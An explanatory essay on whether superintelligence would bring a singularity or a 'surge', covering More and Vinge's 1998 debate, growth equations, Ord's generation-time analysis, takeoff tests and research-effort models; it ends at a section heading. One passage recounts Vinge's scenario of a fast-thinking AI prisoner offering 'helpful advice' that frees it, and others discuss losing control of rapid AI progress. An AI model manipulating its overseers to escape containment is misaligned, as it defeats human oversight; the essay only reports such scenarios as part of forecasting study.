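# Singularity or surge: how the number of superintelligences and the size of their advantage set the speed of change

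## More's 1998 reply to Vinge and its two variables

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which minds more capable than today's humans drive change so quickly that the past is no longer a guide to the future. The term can mean growth that would reach infinity at a finite date or, more loosely, change so fast that old rules stop applying within days or weeks. The usual trigger is superintelligence, meaning an AI, an enhanced human or a group of either that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all mental work.

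In 1998 the philosopher Max More argued that superintelligence probably would not bring a singularity, even in the loose sense. He proposed that the pace of change depends on how many superintelligences are at work and how far they outperform everyone else. He expected a "surge", a large acceleration that stays continuous.

### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

The idea that More was answering goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth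 century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. His argument doesn't establish how fast the explosion would be, and it would be slow if each machine needed ten years to design the next.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He saw four routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological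 improvement of the brain. The first three depended on better hardware, and he based his dates largely on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades.

Vinge's paper became famous for its account of the aftermath. He wrote that change would throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He could offer only the rise of humankind as an analogy for what the world would look like a month or two later, or even a day or two. This is a singularity in the loose sense. Vinge later regretted that the word suggests something becoming infinite, which he had never meant.

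### The 1998 symposium

By the late 1990s the concept had a large following but, in Robin Hanson's view, very little serious criticism. Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley and later an economist at George Mason University, wrote in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen did, including More. The physicist Freeman Dyson, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Good were also invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the thirteen, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join a discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology.

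Most of the criticism targeted Vinge's claim that humans could know nothing about a world run by superhumans. More's reply focused instead on the timing, which Hanson's comment also disputed.

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

More was a leading advocate of transhumanism, the view that people can and should use technology to outgrow human limits, and he hoped to become a superintelligence himself. He had no doubt that human-level AI would arrive at some point, but he disputed two assumptions he found in the scenario, both of which Vinge quoted in his reply. One is that after human-level AI, superintelligence "will follow quickly and almost automatically". The other is that once superintelligence exists, everything changes within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

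More accepted human-level AI but questioned what was supposed to follow from it, whereas he noticed that audiences tended to do the opposite. He granted that a human-level program could easily be made to think faster by running it on a faster computer. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and illustrated it in 1993 with a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its jailers. Given years of its own time, the prisoner would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set it free.

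"Strong superhumanity" would take more than faster thinking. To show why, Vinge asked whether a dog that thinks enormously fast could ever reach a human insight, even after a thousand years of experience. At the millionfold speed of the prison example, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and the dog would still have only a dog's mind. More used the same example, writing that the fast dog still cannot play chess, solve differential equations or read one of Vinge's excellent novels.

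The dog example illustrates the difference between a speed advantage, which means thinking the same thoughts faster, and a quality advantage, which means thinking thoughts that no number of ordinary minds would reach. People have a quality advantage over dogs, but it is much less clear whether anything could have one over people. Hanson argued that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly, and Vinge conceded that he had no killer argument against this, only intuitions. Some of what looks like a quality advantage may also come from numbers and good organisation. In the email discussion, of which Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserve fifteen posts, Damien Sullivan pointed out that companies build Boeing 747s even though no single person fully understands one.

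An outsider might also struggle to tell the two advantages apart. Vinge made this point about uploads, human minds copied into computers. He wrote that speeding them up would not make them much greater within themselves, but that to the outside world a form of superhumanity would exist.

More begins his case against a quick jump to superintelligence with the limits of pure speed. A superfast mind of human quality would still need the cooperation of slower minds, and it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would have no richer an imagination than ours and would get lost in long chains of reasoning just as we do. It might not want to spend its time making minds smarter, since other pursuits could interest it as much.

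He then asked why human-level AI should be able to create something smarter when cognitive scientists, who already have human-level intelligence, had not yet done so. One AI may think much faster than one person, but many people can match it by dividing the work. More thought that researchers needed fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that faster thinking would not make much difference without them.

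The point about experiments is the strongest of these, because it holds however clever the experimenter is. The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker. A modest number of researchers, working at human speed for a few decades, had not solved the problem by 1998, but that is poor evidence about what a million researchers could do at a thousand times that speed. The remark about dividing up work can also support the opposite conclusion. If a community of people can do the work of one fast mind, then one fast mind can do the work of a community, and millions of fast minds would amount to a research community larger than any in history.

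More accepted that progress would speed up, and he thought the step beyond superintelligence should be easier than the step to it. He denied only that the jump would be easy and immediate. Enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, which would still be rapid by historical standards.

### From superintelligence to a changed world

In the second half of the comment, More granted for the sake of argument that a leap well beyond human intelligence would come suddenly. He still expected its effects on the world to be gradual. He remarked that the idea of superintelligence transforming everything overnight comes more easily to a computer scientist than to an economist.

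More argues that a superintelligence must work with people, corporations and other machines to alter the world, and that it will need plenty of money. Turning its ideas into physical things will take time unless advanced robotics and nanotechnology (the building of objects atom by atom) are already in place when it appears. Purely intellectual progress might be fast, but most of its projects will move at the speed of the large, slow organisations that dominate the economy. As it joins that economy, it will speed up other processes and, slightly, the economy as a whole. More's example is the business computer, which firms had used for decades before any gain in productivity became apparent.

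More's argument assumes, without defending the assumption, that the superintelligence remains one participant among many and continues to need the others. Vinge rejected this premise in his reply to a different contributor, the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. Vinge thought it plausible that the "transcendent critters" would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on those who stayed behind. If so, the slow organisations would no longer set the pace. Neither More nor Vinge offered evidence about how long such independence would take to build, though much of the argument depends on it.

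### The two variables

More named his two variables, the number of superintelligences and the size of their advantage, only near the end of his comment. He gave three cases, the first two in his discussion of speed and the third in his closing paragraphs.

| Who does the thinking | Their advantage | What More expected |
|---|---|---|
| A few superfast minds of human quality | Speed only | Little visible difference in the world |
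| Millions of superfast minds collaborating on science, technology and organisation | Speed, multiplied by number | Impressively swift improvement, but no radical break |
| People augmented by machines, spreading quickly through the population | Not specified; it comes from joining human and machine | More rapid change, slowed by sticky institutions: a surge |

He thought the augmented people were the most likely of the three. He also thought the number of superintelligences matters even when their quality is very high. In his view, one or a few would not speed up the economy or technology very much, and even a greatly advanced one would make no dramatic difference beside billions of augmented humans.

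More did not say how fast "superfast" is, how many "a few" could be, or what rate of growth would count as impressively swift. His description of a surge would fit an economy that doubled every year as well as one that doubled every fifteen years, though living through them would be very different. He also did not consider millions of AIs with a large *quality* advantage and no human partners. Both of his variables would be at their highest in that case, and his conclusion is hardest to accept there without further argument.

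### Vinge's answer on timing

Vinge answered the two halves of the comment differently. On the jump to superintelligence, he added to More's case by describing a future in which even human-level AI never arrives. He imagined analysts in 2050 blaming the failure on "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the power of its hardware. Every tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so going from one million units of computing power to ten million would help no more than going from one to ten. Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, but he suggested a way to find out. If programmers went on building very large systems by deterministic "software engineering", he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, more biological methods, the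 Singularity was likely on its way. This has held up fairly well as a forecast of method, since the leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks that developers train on data instead of writing line by line, but it does not settle how fast the transition goes.

Vinge's direct reply to More about speed was two sentences long. He pointed to reasons he had given elsewhere for expecting a "superfast" transition, and said that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it. The reasons were in his answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Hanson (1998) quoted them in *Singularity*, a post to the email list. Vinge argued that before humans, life adapted by natural selection, a kind of simulation that runs no faster than the world itself because every trial is an actual life. Humans adapt several orders of magnitude faster because they can run trials in their heads, and computers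 will run trials faster than brains can. Vinge thought the resulting speed-up would plausibly "have the appearance of 'Verticality' over the human phase".

Bostrom used the word "verticality" for a curve of progress so steep that it looks vertical. Nothing in Vinge's version becomes infinite. How steep the curve looks depends on the observer's own pace. A process that runs thousands of times faster than human life looks vertical to a person, much as human history would look vertical on a chart of evolution.

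Simulation only partly answers More's argument. It can shorten the wait for experiments, one of the things More said would slow change, but only where the simulator is accurate, and making it accurate requires measurements of the real world. It does less to speed up building a factory or persuading a company to change.

Hanson instead objected to the idea, which he attributed to Vinge, that the rate of progress rises with the speed of the processors involved. If progress means economic growth, history fits this idea poorly. Growth rates rose greatly from a hundred thousand years ago until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. Over the last century, computers became vastly faster, but growth rates hardly changed. In his own comment, Hanson had argued that faster or smarter minds might bring a one-time jump in output without a lasting rise in the growth rate. Hal Finney,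 a programmer on the list, replied that computers presumably would not affect growth until they supplied enough of the world's total thinking power. They did not yet, but might supply most of it within a few decades. Hanson answered that if computing power kept growing at its then-current rate after it came to dominate the economy, the economy might double every two years or so, and he was not sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario.

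The exchange ended in some exasperation on 16 September, when Hanson wrote "O.K. Uncle" and complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when superhumans do. In Hanson's view, Vinge had dramatic opinions about speed but would not defend them. That day's posts also included Vinge's private odds, with his warning that betting was really foolish. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, meaning an extremely fast passage to superintelligence, arising from finely distributed computer systems. His second most likely outcome was no Singularity at all, because people never learn to manage complex software. Machine amplification of human intelligence, which More thought the most likely path, tied for third with a scenario called Metaman, which Vinge expected to be "gentle". More and Vinge disagreed about speed partly because they expected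 different kinds of superintelligence.

### The surge after 1998

More's 1998 comment ended with the line "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity", but by 2002 he had softened that opposition. More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, discuss three meanings of "Singularity" that More had distinguished: a horizon beyond which prediction fails, a runaway of AIs that leaves humans behind, and a surge. He now counted the surge as a kind of Singularity because a historically brief passage from human to posthuman life would be an unprecedented break, even though the rate of change "need not remotely approach infinity". People might be at different stages of this passage at the same time. He expected the surge no earlier than 2020 and probably no later than 2100, with a best guess of around mid-century. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose date was about 2045, said their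 estimates were perhaps five years apart.

The disagreement was mainly about what would slow change down, and much less about the date. More objected that Kurzweil's equations for the growth of computing power may describe the invention of technologies well but not their adoption. From his consulting work he knew of firms that bought good software for managing customer relations and failed with it because they had not reorganised themselves around it. Different technologies would advance at different rates, he said, "with the slower holding back the faster". He admitted that he could not model this formally and that the delay might be two years or twenty. He also made a concession that weakens the 1998 position. Once people can fully understand and adjust their own thinking and emotions, human limits would no longer slow change, and Kurzweil's equations might then understate the final stage.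 On that view, a surge could end in something close to a singularity, in the loose sense.

More (2009), in *Singularity and Surge Scenarios*, sorted possible futures into five levels of change, from technological regression up to the Singularity, and split each level by whether change happens freely or by central direction. Surges belong to the fourth level, which he labelled constrained exponential change, where technology advances rapidly, sometimes slows, then speeds up again. The Singularity is super-exponential, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. More listed factors that favour a surge, including organisational inertia, sunk costs, activist opposition and regulation, with American nuclear power as his example. He also listed "failure to achieve super-intelligent AI". This changes his claim from 1998, when he expected a surge even if superintelligence arrived.

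*Max More On Transhumanism And The Singularity* (2012), an article on the website 33rd Square, quotes More as finding the Singularity "a little bit too 'singular'", since it seems to assume that many technologies converge and take off at the same pace. He thought a surge more likely, or a series of surges, each of which gradually tails off or flattens. He contrasted this with a Singularity whose curves go vertical and reach an infinite rate of change in finite time. Vinge had disowned that strict sense of the term in 1998, and it is easier to argue against than change that merely looks vertical to the people living through it.

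More returned to the subject in 2025, publishing "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" on 22 June and "The Non-Singular Singularity" on 24 August in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*. One reader quotes him, apparently from the August essay, as saying it is important to discuss whether to expect an "IE", evidently an intelligence explosion, once AI reaches human level or beyond. More had put the same question to Vinge in 1998.

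## What separates a Singularity from very fast growth

More expected the curve of progress to steepen after superintelligence arrived but to stay well short of vertical. To check that claim, one has to know which kinds of growth lead to a vertical curve and which only lead to a steep one. Most models start from one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent p describes the feedback, or how strongly better technology speeds up further improvement. Doubling A doubles the rate of progress if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

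Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. Technology at first improves by 10% a year whatever the value of p, but the curves soon separate.

| Value of p | Years taken by the first three doublings | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.7, 6.2, 5.8 | Year 100 |
| 2 | 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Year 10 |

When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, so the growth rate and the doubling time stay constant. When p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 5 years, the doubling times (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on) add up to 10 years, so A passes every finite level before year 10. The curve then has a vertical asymptote, and growth that leads to one is called singular,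 which is the strict sense of a Singularity.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) shows that if A starts at 1 and grows at least as fast as the equation with p above 1, it reaches infinity within 1/(k(p − 1)) years. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, A never reaches infinity.

The same formula shows that a singular curve can be slow. With p = 1.1, the first three doublings take about 19 years, against 21 years for the plain exponential. An observer with noisy data would struggle to tell the two curves apart, even though only the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in a finite time. An exponential with k = 1 doubles about every eight months but has no vertical asymptote.

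The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over most of the last million years, the percentage growth rate of the world's population was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a singular curve to two thousand years of world population. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalls that this curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, and notes, a month before that date, that the population was still finite. A singular curve can fit a long stretch of history well and still give a useless end date.

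Li and colleagues also ask what happens if improvements arrive at random moments instead of smoothly. The threshold stays at p = 1, but the single end date becomes a spread of possible dates. Even for someone who knew all the parameters, the uncertainty about the time left would stay the same proportion of that time as the end approached. If p might be only barely above 1, the average wait is infinite, although the explosion is certain to come.

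### Growth that beats every exponential but never ends

In the equation above, all super-exponential growth is singular. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this comes from the choice of equation and is not true in general.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, lets the rate of progress be any function of A, written f(A). Climbing a small distance takes a time equal to that distance divided by f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. Provided f(A) stays above zero on the way up, the curve has a vertical asymptote if and only if this integral is finite. For the p = 2 example, the integral is exactly 10 years.

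Super-exponential growth requires less than a Singularity does. The growth rate, f(A)/A, only has to rise eventually above every fixed level. The simplest function that meets this requirement but not the one for a Singularity is A multiplied by its own logarithm. It produces doubly exponential growth, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially, but A still remains finite at all times, as it does under ordinary exponential growth. Starting from 2, with k again 0.1, A would be about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and 1.1 million after thirty. An ordinary exponential with the same start and the same k would reach only about 40 in thirty years.

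Ord gives a case where such a rule might hold. Suppose that A is the number of AI researchers, and that each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. Kurzweil also preferred this form, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. That reason places him closer to More than their 2002 exchange might suggest. Ord still regards the gap as narrow when change is continuous, since a slight tendency for ideas to become harder to find would push growth out of it.

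The gap matters for anyone trying to detect a Singularity from data. Jafari and colleagues propose a practical test that measures how steeply the rate of improvement rises with capability, which amounts to estimating p from logged figures on computing, power and benchmark scores. If p is above 1, runaway growth is possible. But Ord's condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity, and a measurement covers only a short stretch. Feedback that is weak now can become strong later, or the reverse. Suppose that some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would rise in a straight line and A would stay finite for ever, though economists used to the power-law equation might read those three months as the start of a singular curve. A measured p above 1 is some evidence for singular growth, but it can't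 establish it without an assumption about the shape of the whole curve.

### Feedback that comes in steps

All these equations assume that each improvement speeds up the next one immediately. But in Good's chain of machines designing better machines, each round takes time. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with epidemics, where it is the time between one infection and the infections it causes.

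If every round takes the same time, growth can never be singular, however strong the feedback is. Only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date, and each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is finite on every date.

The p = 2 example changes completely when the gains arrive once a year. Each year, A rises by 0.1 × A², using the value of A at the start of that year.

| Year | A with continuous feedback | A with one-year steps |
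|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | Infinite | 6.1 |
| 13 | – | 58 |
| 15 | – | 16,250 |
| 16 | – | 26 million |

At year 10, when the smooth curve has become infinite, the stepped curve has reached only 6.1. It is still finite at year 15, and even at year 1,000. But from about year 13 the number of digits in A roughly doubles every year, so growth is again doubly exponential. A continuous model produces that kind of growth only under a carefully chosen rule, but in a model with fixed steps, any feedback stronger than proportional makes growth super-exponential without making it singular.

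The result also holds without discrete steps if progress today depends on the level of A some fixed time ago. This matters because progress in AI may not come in steps, since many teams make overlapping improvements. Li and colleagues prove for one such model that any fixed delay, however short, prevents the explosion, and that the logarithm of A still grows exponentially.

### Generation times that shrink towards zero

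A Singularity therefore needs ever shorter generations. By Ord's theorem, growth in steps is singular exactly when two conditions hold. The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. A must also rise without limit over those generations.

A Singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If the generations last 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, and there is no Singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power A. If they shrink slightly faster, with the nth generation lasting 1 divided by n to the power 1.01 years, the total is finite. A Singularity then follows even if the generations add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on to A. Whether there is a Singularity therefore depends mainly on how quickly the generations shorten, and hardly at all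 on how much each one adds to A.

The clearest example comes from Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. In 1985, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, argued that the doubling time would fall to two years once artificial research capacity matched that of the whole human computer science community. In Ord's simplified version of what follows, the first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes half a year. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on ends at year 4.

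Solomonoff's own model is more complicated because it includes money. Spending buys AI researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper, so the same spending buys researchers faster. Once the community is large, its growth follows the p = 2 rule. If one year's spending at the initial prices would buy the equivalent of the human community, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. At a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21.5. Limited money does slow growth, as More said it would, but the feedback in this model is so strong that cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long.

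Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped being valid, and he identified the weak point as the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. Each past improvement had depended on a radically new technology, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that others would follow.

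Ord's reason for doubt is more general. He thinks each feedback loop probably has some minimum duration. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the whole infinite series lasts ten years. After 38 generations, each takes less than a week, and all the rest have to fit into the last nine or ten weeks. In that time, designing, training and testing a new system would have to take a minute, then a second, and eventually less than any given length of time. Some loops are already short. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But a scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and if nothing else changes, the gains from rewriting it soon run out. Better methods of pretraining, the long first stage of a model's training, take months. A successor to today's most advanced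 chip-printing technology would take decades.

More made much the same point without the mathematics in 1998, when he wrote that a superfast mind must still run experiments and wait for the results. Ord's theorem makes his argument much stronger against a Singularity in the strict sense, because any delay that cannot shrink below some fixed length, however short, is enough to rule one out.

Doubling times are a poor way to tell a Singularity from very fast growth. In the example with one-year steps, the generation time never changes, but the doubling time of A falls towards zero because a single step eventually multiplies A many times over. Ord suggests that AI companies should report their generation times.

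### What A measures

The shape of a curve also depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a fairly steady rate on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Elo is logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A claim that progress is super-exponential may therefore be true on one reasonable scale and false on another. Singular growth depends less on the choice of scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, so does its logarithm.

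Other changes of scale can produce a literal Singularity while the world stays fairly ordinary. If A is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, A becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes, even though its accuracy has only risen to 100%. Ord notes that the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is somewhat like this. It measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by how long a skilled person would need to do them. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in the test, but the system might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

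### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Takeoff speed can also be defined by economic growth instead of capability. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year one. People would therefore see very rapid growth before they saw extremely rapid growth.

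A "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a sudden jump. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. During the postwar boom, its fastest sustained expansion, it grew at about 5% a year, which doubles it in about 14 years. A takeoff that passed Christiano's test would start with growth more than three times as fast as that, then double output in one year. The blog article *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives this as one reason Tom Davidson, who models the effects of AI on growth, dislikes the terms.

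Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for past periods that fail the test, in which economic output doubled in some number of years without having previously doubled in four times as many. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those periods are sparse, but if they are right, a takeoff that fails the test would accelerate more abruptly than anything in the last five thousand years. The ancient doublings were still slow in the everyday sense, taking one thousand and six thousand years. Kokotajlo also quotes Bostrom's definitions, which depend only on duration: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A takeoff lasting several years could therefore be slow by Christiano's definition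 but moderate by Bostrom's.

Christiano's test does not distinguish a surge from a Singularity. If A in the smooth p = 2 example is world output, then output doubles between year 2 and year 6, and its first one-year doubling runs from year 8 to year 9. This is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition, even though output becomes infinite at year 10.

The opposite can happen too. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an online essay, points out that AI could develop gradually and still fail the test if it remains a small part of the economy until late. Suppose AI makes up 0.1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows at 3%. After two years, total output is only 16% above where it started. Soon afterwards it begins its first one-year doubling, with no four-year doubling before it. Yet AI output has grown at the same exponential rate throughout, and the economy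 seems to jump because AI has gone from a small part of it to a large one.

### Whether a surge would be slow enough to manage

Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion looks a lot like More's surge. Progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, generations become shorter and the growth rate climbs. When the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a new exponential at machine speed, and later it levels off as the systems approach some limit. More had described surges that tail off or flatten in this way, so he has the better argument about the shape of the curve.

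We can infer little from the shape of the growth curve about whether people could keep up. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers accepts that physics rules out infinite speed and infinite intelligence. But he thinks human brains are unlikely to be close to the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level in a fairly short time. This is compatible with More's expectation of continuous change.

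In the example with one-year steps, no Singularity ever comes, but growth can still outpace lawmaking. If a parliament notices at year 13 that something needs regulating and takes two years to pass a law, A rises from 58 to about 16,250 in that time. Growth can also cause trouble without accelerating. Ord gives the case of AI that makes research ten times faster and then stops improving the pace. Each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human rate, on a curve of the same basic shape as before. Solomonoff thought that his model would fail before it reached infinity, but that the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold first. He compared the effect to receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers in a single year.

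Whether change is too fast depends on how quickly people can notice it and respond. In a review of how faster computing affects society, Sandberg (2018) argues that speed can make people lose control because they cannot track what is happening, and that competition may push them to accept less safety. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study, that annual assessments will come too late to inform decisions if AI with transformative capabilities emerges in the late 2020s.

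More's case for gradual change rested partly on the absence of an infinity, but he also argued that superintelligences would need money, cooperation and physical equipment, which would limit the pace of change. In Ord's terms, many of these needs are reasons to think that the minimum generation time is long. If each generation improves A by 10%, A can grow by at most 10% a year when the minimum is a year, and about 142-fold a year when it is a week. Neither curve is singular, and More's 1998 range of years to centuries is too wide to show which he had in mind.

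## How the number of superintelligences affects the pace of change

In More's view, a few superintelligences would change little, while millions of them would bring impressively swift improvement. The growth equation dA/dt = k × A^p has no term for the number of minds at work, so it can't be used to test this. In *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that includes one.

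### An equation for ideas

Many growth models of the time implied that a world with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast for ever. Jones objected that the record of the industrialised economies did not fit this, and he changed the part of the model that describes research. In the notation that Ord uses, progress in technology is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is again the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is.

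The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, determines how much faster progress gets when research effort doubles. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 41% more, because researchers working at the same time partly repeat each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.

The exponent β, the difficulty parameter, determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology as δ × L^λ / A^β. If β is 3 and λ is 1, then once technology has doubled, the same percentage improvement takes eight times as many researchers. This is called the fishing-out effect because people find the easiest ideas first, as they catch the easiest fish first.

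Setting β to zero gives the older models, in which the growth rate simply follows research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) checked this against data on industries, products and firms, and found in every case that research effort was rising while research productivity fell. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers today as it did in the early 1970s. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that these findings imply a β of about 0.2 for chips, 6 or 7 for corn and soybeans, and roughly 3 for the American economy as a whole, if λ is 1.

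With a fixed number of researchers, the equation reduces to the earlier one with p = 1 − β. Since β is positive, p is below 1, so growth slows down however large the fixed workforce is. Steady growth requires a growing workforce. If L grows at n% a year, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. With λ = 1, β = 3 and research effort growing 3% a year, technology grows 1% a year, about what Jones attributes to new ideas in the United States since the 1950s.

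### From one superintelligence to a million

The UN Statistics Division (2026), in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, puts the number of researchers in 2023 at 1,486 per million people, or about 12 million worldwide. The statistic measures full-time equivalents and includes master's and doctoral students who do research (Our World in Data, *Number of R&D researchers per million people*, 2025). It probably misses some research, such as the effort of starting a new firm, which Jones suggests should arguably count. This section uses a round figure of 10 million.

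More's first case is a superfast mind of human quality. If it thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and does the work of a thousand researchers, it adds 0.01% to the world's research effort. The human research workforce has been growing by 4.4% a year, which adds more than a thousand people every day.

The effect of larger numbers, with λ = 1 and β = 3, is as follows.

| AIs, each 1,000 times as fast as a person | World research effort | Growth rate of technology at first | Long-run level of technology, against the old path |
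|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0001 times | 1.0001% | 1.00003 times |
| 1,000 | 1.1 times | 1.1% | 1.03 times |
| 10,000 | 2 times | 2% | 1.26 times |
| 100,000 | 11 times | 11% | 2.2 times |
| 1,000,000 | 101 times | 101% | 4.7 times |

On these assumptions, More's "a few" could be as many as a thousand without much changing the world's total research effort. His claim about small numbers therefore holds up well for technology in general, but it is weaker for a single field. In a field with a thousand full-time researchers, one such AI would double the effort. A handful could transform several small fields while barely changing the world total, and this would matter a great deal if one of those fields were AI research.

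### The surge, worked through

Suppose a million of these AIs start work on the same day, and total research effort then keeps growing at 3% a year as before. The growth rate of technology jumps from 1% to 101% a year, which would raise technology 2.7-fold in a year if it lasted. But the rate soon drops because each advance uses up some of the easier ideas.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate of technology | Level of technology | Level without the AIs |
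|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| 5 | 7% | 2.59 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 4% | 3.31 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2% | 4.38 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1.3% | 7.07 | 1.65 |

Half of the increase in the growth rate disappears in about four months. After ten years, technology is at about 3.3 times its starting level, instead of 1.1 times. In the long run it grows at 1% a year again, but its level stays about 4.7 times as high as on the old path. With 12 million human researchers instead of 10 million, that multiple would be about 4.4.

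This is a surge in More's sense, but it would be rough to live through. The first month would bring roughly seven and a half years of progress at the old rate, and the first year roughly 47. Those early figures are the least reliable, because they hold only if thinking is all that limits the pace of research. Experiments and other tasks that AI cannot speed up would spread the gain over a longer period.

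Duplicated research would also spread the gain over a longer period. Past growth mainly constrains the ratio of λ to β, so anyone who sets λ at 0.5 should also lower β to 1.5 to fit the same record. A 101-fold rise in effort then makes progress only ten times as fast. Growth jumps to 10% a year, and technology rises 1.9-fold in the first decade. The long-run multiple is still 4.7, because it depends only on the ratio. If λ is 0.5 but β stays at 3, the long-run multiple falls to about 2.2.

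The result is much more sensitive to how fast ideas run out. With λ = 1 and the β of 6 or 7 found for corn and soybeans, a hundred times the research effort would about double yields in the long run. With the β of 0.2 found for chips, the same increase would raise their density ten-billion-fold, which would require transistors far smaller than atoms. The equation includes no physical limits, so the result for chips is not a forecast, but it suggests that the same number of superintelligences could change some industries enormously and others modestly.

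### Why a one-time gain does not raise growth for ever

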